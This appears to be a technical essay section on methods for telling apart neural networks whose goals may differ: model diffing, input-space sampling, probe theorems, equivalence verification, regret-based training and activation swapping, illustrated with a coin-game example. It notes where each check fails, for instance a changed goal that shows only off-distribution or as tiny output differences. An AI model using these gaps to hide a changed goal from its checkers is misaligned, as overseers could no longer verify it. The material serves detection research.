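A search for distinguishing inputs can start from an input on which the networks agree. At c = e = 2, A and C both output 3, but a small increase in c raises A's output and leaves C's unchanged. Repeatedly changing the input to widen this gap leads directly to inputs where c and e differ. This works only if the networks respond differently to small changes at the starting input. The version of A with an extra unit ReLU(c − 2) and a readout of −100 behaves exactly like A near c = 1, so a search that starts there fails because no small change makes their outputs differ.

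Text changes in discrete steps, so researchers working on language models usually look for disagreement in existing text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one attempt:

1. Measure the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities at each position.
2. Divide it by the models' combined uncertainty, to favour positions where they actively disagree.
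3. Let both models continue the text from those positions.
4. Ask another language model to describe how the continuations differ.

The method found mainly low-level differences and no more interesting ones. A method based on sparse autoencoders had the same problem.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful method. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a hypothesis about how they differ, which the researchers then test statistically on separate prompts. This guards against chance differences, but it cannot reveal a difference that none of the prompts brings out.

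### Sampling the whole input space

In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) measure how often two classifiers give the same label, once on test data and once on points drawn uniformly from the input space. The second measurement does not rely on existing data. In the coin game, A and C agree on every training input but on only three of the nine combinations of c and e from 0 to 2.

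Santos and colleagues compared a full decision tree with a pruned one on each of 92 datasets. Agreement on test data was mostly high, often above 0.7. Agreement on 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the input space ranged from almost 0 to 1, with a median of about 0.52. On several datasets, the two trees agreed on more than 80% of the test data but on less than 30% of the input space.

The size of the gap partly reflects how heavily they pruned the trees. They chose the strongest pruning setting in each sequence, which they describe as the point where only the root remains. Such a tree gives every input the same label, so it would disagree with a full tree over much of the space. In a more convincing artificial example, a support vector machine and a neural network both reached 94% accuracy but agreed on only 45% of the space.

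Uniform sampling can also miss important differences. Santos and colleagues argue that two models that agree across the whole space must also agree on the test data, but this holds only if they agree at every point. In another of their examples, two classifiers agreed on 95% of the space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, because many test points fell in the narrow bands where they disagreed. A changed goal could likewise affect a model's outputs only in a small region.

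The sampling range matters too. Santos and colleagues drew each feature from the range of values it had in training. In the coin game, sampling this way would cover new combinations of c and e but not c = 3, where the extra unit with a readout of −100 takes effect.

The method is also hard to extend to images or text. The datasets used with it had between 4 and 649 features, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Choosing all of those at random produces static, which contains neither a coin nor the end of a level. Two agents may well respond differently to static, but that would be little evidence about their goals.

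### How many probes are enough?

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, September 2026) proves a stronger guarantee than sampling gives. The theorem covers network designs with q adjustable parameters and analytic activation functions, a class of smooth functions that includes tanh. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 probe inputs, two networks of the same design that give equal outputs on all the probes compute the same function everywhere. Similarly, n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

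Suppose we replace ReLU with tanh in A and C. Each network then has four incoming weights, two biases and two readouts, so q is 8 and almost any 17 probes are enough. Training inputs are an exception, because c equals e in all of them and the tanh versions of A and C still agree whenever c equals e. No number of training inputs would separate the two networks, so the probes must include inputs where c and e differ.

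The theorem also concerns exact equality and doesn't bound the size of the difference the probes will reveal. If c and e differ by only 0.001 on every probe, the outputs of A and C will differ by a few thousandths at most. A checker would probably dismiss this as ordinary variation between two trained networks.

For ReLU networks, no finite set of probes is enough. Sarangi and colleagues show that a network with three hidden units can produce a narrow tent between two neighbouring probes, which changes the function but none of the recorded outputs. They can prove only that, with enough probes drawn at random from some distribution, any network that matches the target on all of them is probably close to it on average over that distribution. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a different distribution, where a changed goal would show.

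Another obstacle is that the theorem requires about 14 billion probes for a smooth network with 7 billion parameters. Recording hidden activations as well as outputs greatly reduces this number. For fully connected networks with suitable activation functions, one more probe than the width of the widest layer is enough, except for unusual weights. That would be three probes for the smooth versions of A and C. The activations before and after each layer give linear equations that can be solved for its weights.

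The saving makes networks harder to compare. Hidden activations now match only if the weights match unit by unit, so a network with reordered units fails the test even though its function is the same. Sarangi and colleagues handle reordering by processing each layer's activations in a way that ignores unit order.

For attention layers, d(2h + 1) + 1 specially chosen probes are enough to separate the two cases, where d is the dimension of the token vectors and h is the number of heads. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, that is a feasible 266,241 probes. But the proof does not cover feed-forward layers or normalisation, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

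### Proving that two networks agree

Another approach is to prove that two networks agree on every input in a region. Deciding whether they agree exactly is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay within a tolerance ε is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for deciding whether two classifiers always choose the same label.

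*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* shows how to turn a logical formula into a network with two hidden layers that outputs zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution. Checking whether this network equals the zero network therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. If the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, is true, the worst-case time for this check must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

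Keeping the number of inputs small helps only somewhat. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers networks that grow while the number of inputs, d, stays fixed. Under the same conjecture, the worst-case time grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent that rises at least in proportion to d.

Practical tools can still succeed on small networks that resemble each other. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, tracks the largest possible difference between two networks layer by layer. Suppose c lies between 0 and 2. Calculated separately, the outputs of A and B each range from 0 to 3, so these ranges alone would allow a difference anywhere from −3 to 3. But if someone has already reversed B's reordering and rescaling, the two networks have equal weights, and the tracked difference is zero at every layer. If the result for a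 region is inconclusive, VeryDiff splits the region in two and checks each half.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned copies of networks, which had some weights removed to make them faster. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The first two rows concern outputs that stay within a tolerance.

| Networks | Agreement proved by VeryDiff | Agreement proved by α,β-CROWN |
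|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets, confident predictions only | 77 | 18 |

On digits, α,β-CROWN found inputs on which the networks disagreed in 110 cases, compared with 62 for VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues warn that VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the difference in weights grows, so aligning two networks before verifying them should help. This may be a better use of weight matching than measuring loss barriers.

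The proofs for digits cover only small regions around particular images. Over large regions, it is usually impossible to prove that a pruned classifier always chooses the same label as the original, because pruning nearly always changes the label somewhere. For the particle-jet networks, Teuber and colleagues therefore required agreement only where the original network's confidence exceeded a threshold. This requirement is reasonable for a pruned classifier, but it could miss changed goals on inputs unlike the training data, where the original may be least confident.

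### Training on levels where the goals differ

Developers can also use distinguishing inputs during training, to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how many distinguishing levels this takes. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α in average return. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best average return, it can stop with this agent whenever α is at most ε.

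Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train the agent against an adversary that selects the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the true goal does badly on distinguishing levels, so the adversary selects more of them. They prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution of levels.

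They tested both kinds of training in three maze games. The cheese usually lay in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. With randomly chosen levels, the agent learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, or 1% in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in the original coin game.

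Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all its versions worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible return for each, was robust in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse in the key game than training on random levels. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

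When none of the starting levels were distinguishing, the method worked only if its edits could create levels that were. It also needs a reward that remains correct on those levels. A checker could compare two trained agents with a similar search for levels where they behave differently, without needing the true reward. The experiments did not test this use.

### Swapping activations between networks

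The methods above change the inputs. Causal comparison changes the activations inside a network and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this with two frozen networks:

1. Learn a rotation of each network's activations that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into the first few coordinates.
2. Run one network, the source, on one input, and the other, the target, on a different input.
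3. Replace the target's first few rotated coordinates with the source's, undo the rotation and let the target continue.
4. Adjust the rotations until the target behaves as predicted, then measure how often it does so on new examples.

If h_s and h_t are the activations of the source and target, and Q_s and Q_t are the rotations, the altered activations are

h = Q_t⁻¹[(I − D)Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s],

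where D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Grant also allows each rotation to rescale the activations by a single factor. The training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and the final score is that of the worst direction. The swaps within a network encourage the rotation to leave out activity that has no effect on behaviour, such as D's third unit.

Grant tested the method on networks that had learned to count by reading a sequence of objects and then producing the same number of response tokens. Recurrent networks carry a running state from one token to the next, and swapping this state between copies trained from different random seeds succeeded. Swaps between recurrent networks and transformers mostly failed, even though CKA was relatively high for their hidden states. The transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens at each step, so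 replacing the activations at one step doesn't replace the count. CKA can show that two sets of activations vary together, but testing whether the network uses them requires an intervention.

The method was also stricter than stitching. Four of the recurrent networks' 128 dimensions were enough for accurate swaps, but stitching worked almost perfectly with only two. Grant points out that a stitch replaces the target's whole vector, so it needs to supply only one workable vector for each behaviour. It can also draw on activity that the source network doesn't use.

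Another experiment used copies of a small DeepSeek language model fine-tuned on toxic or nontoxic text. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one. For nontoxic models, the difference was not significant. This suggests a way to check a new model against known bad ones. But a swap counted as successful if the target produced the tokens that the source had generated, so some of the difference may reflect how similar the models' texts were.

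In the coin game, the result depends on which prediction is tested. A and C pass even on distinguishing inputs if the prediction is that the target will output what the source did. For example, C's activations for c = 2, e = 0 are (0, 0), and they make A output 0, as C did. The swap shows that the two networks read out a score in the same way, but not that they compute the same score.

Predicting which variable the swap should transfer is more informative. Suppose a researcher thinks the activations encode the distance to the coin. If the source has c = 2 and the target has c = 0, the target should output 3 after the swap.

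| Source | Source's input | Target | Target's input | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c = e = 2 | C | c = e = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | c = e = 2 | A | c = e = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | c = 2, e = 0 | A | c = 0, e = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A | c = 2, e = 0 | C | c = 0, e = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | c = 2, e = 0 | A | c = 0, e = 2 | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows that C's activations do not encode the distance to the coin. Every swap succeeds on the training inputs, so detecting this required a distinguishing input, as well as a correct guess about which variable to examine.

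Swapping only some of the activations can reveal more when a network represents both goals. The two networks that stitching could not distinguish both contain A's and C's hidden units but read out different pairs. If we run each network on c = e = 0 and replace only the first pair of activations with those for c = e = 2, the hidden activations become (2, 1, 0, 0). The first network then outputs 3, while the second outputs 0. The swap combines activations from two training inputs in a way that never occurred during training.

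This works if the units of the two networks correspond, as they usually do when one network is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other. If the method has to learn the alignment from training inputs alone, it can match the first network's coin units with the second network's end-of-level units. Every swap then succeeds, so the results again show no difference between the networks. Altering activations may also create patterns that no real input could produce, and the network's response to them may be arbitrary. Grant also acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee that a swap excludes all irrelevant activity.
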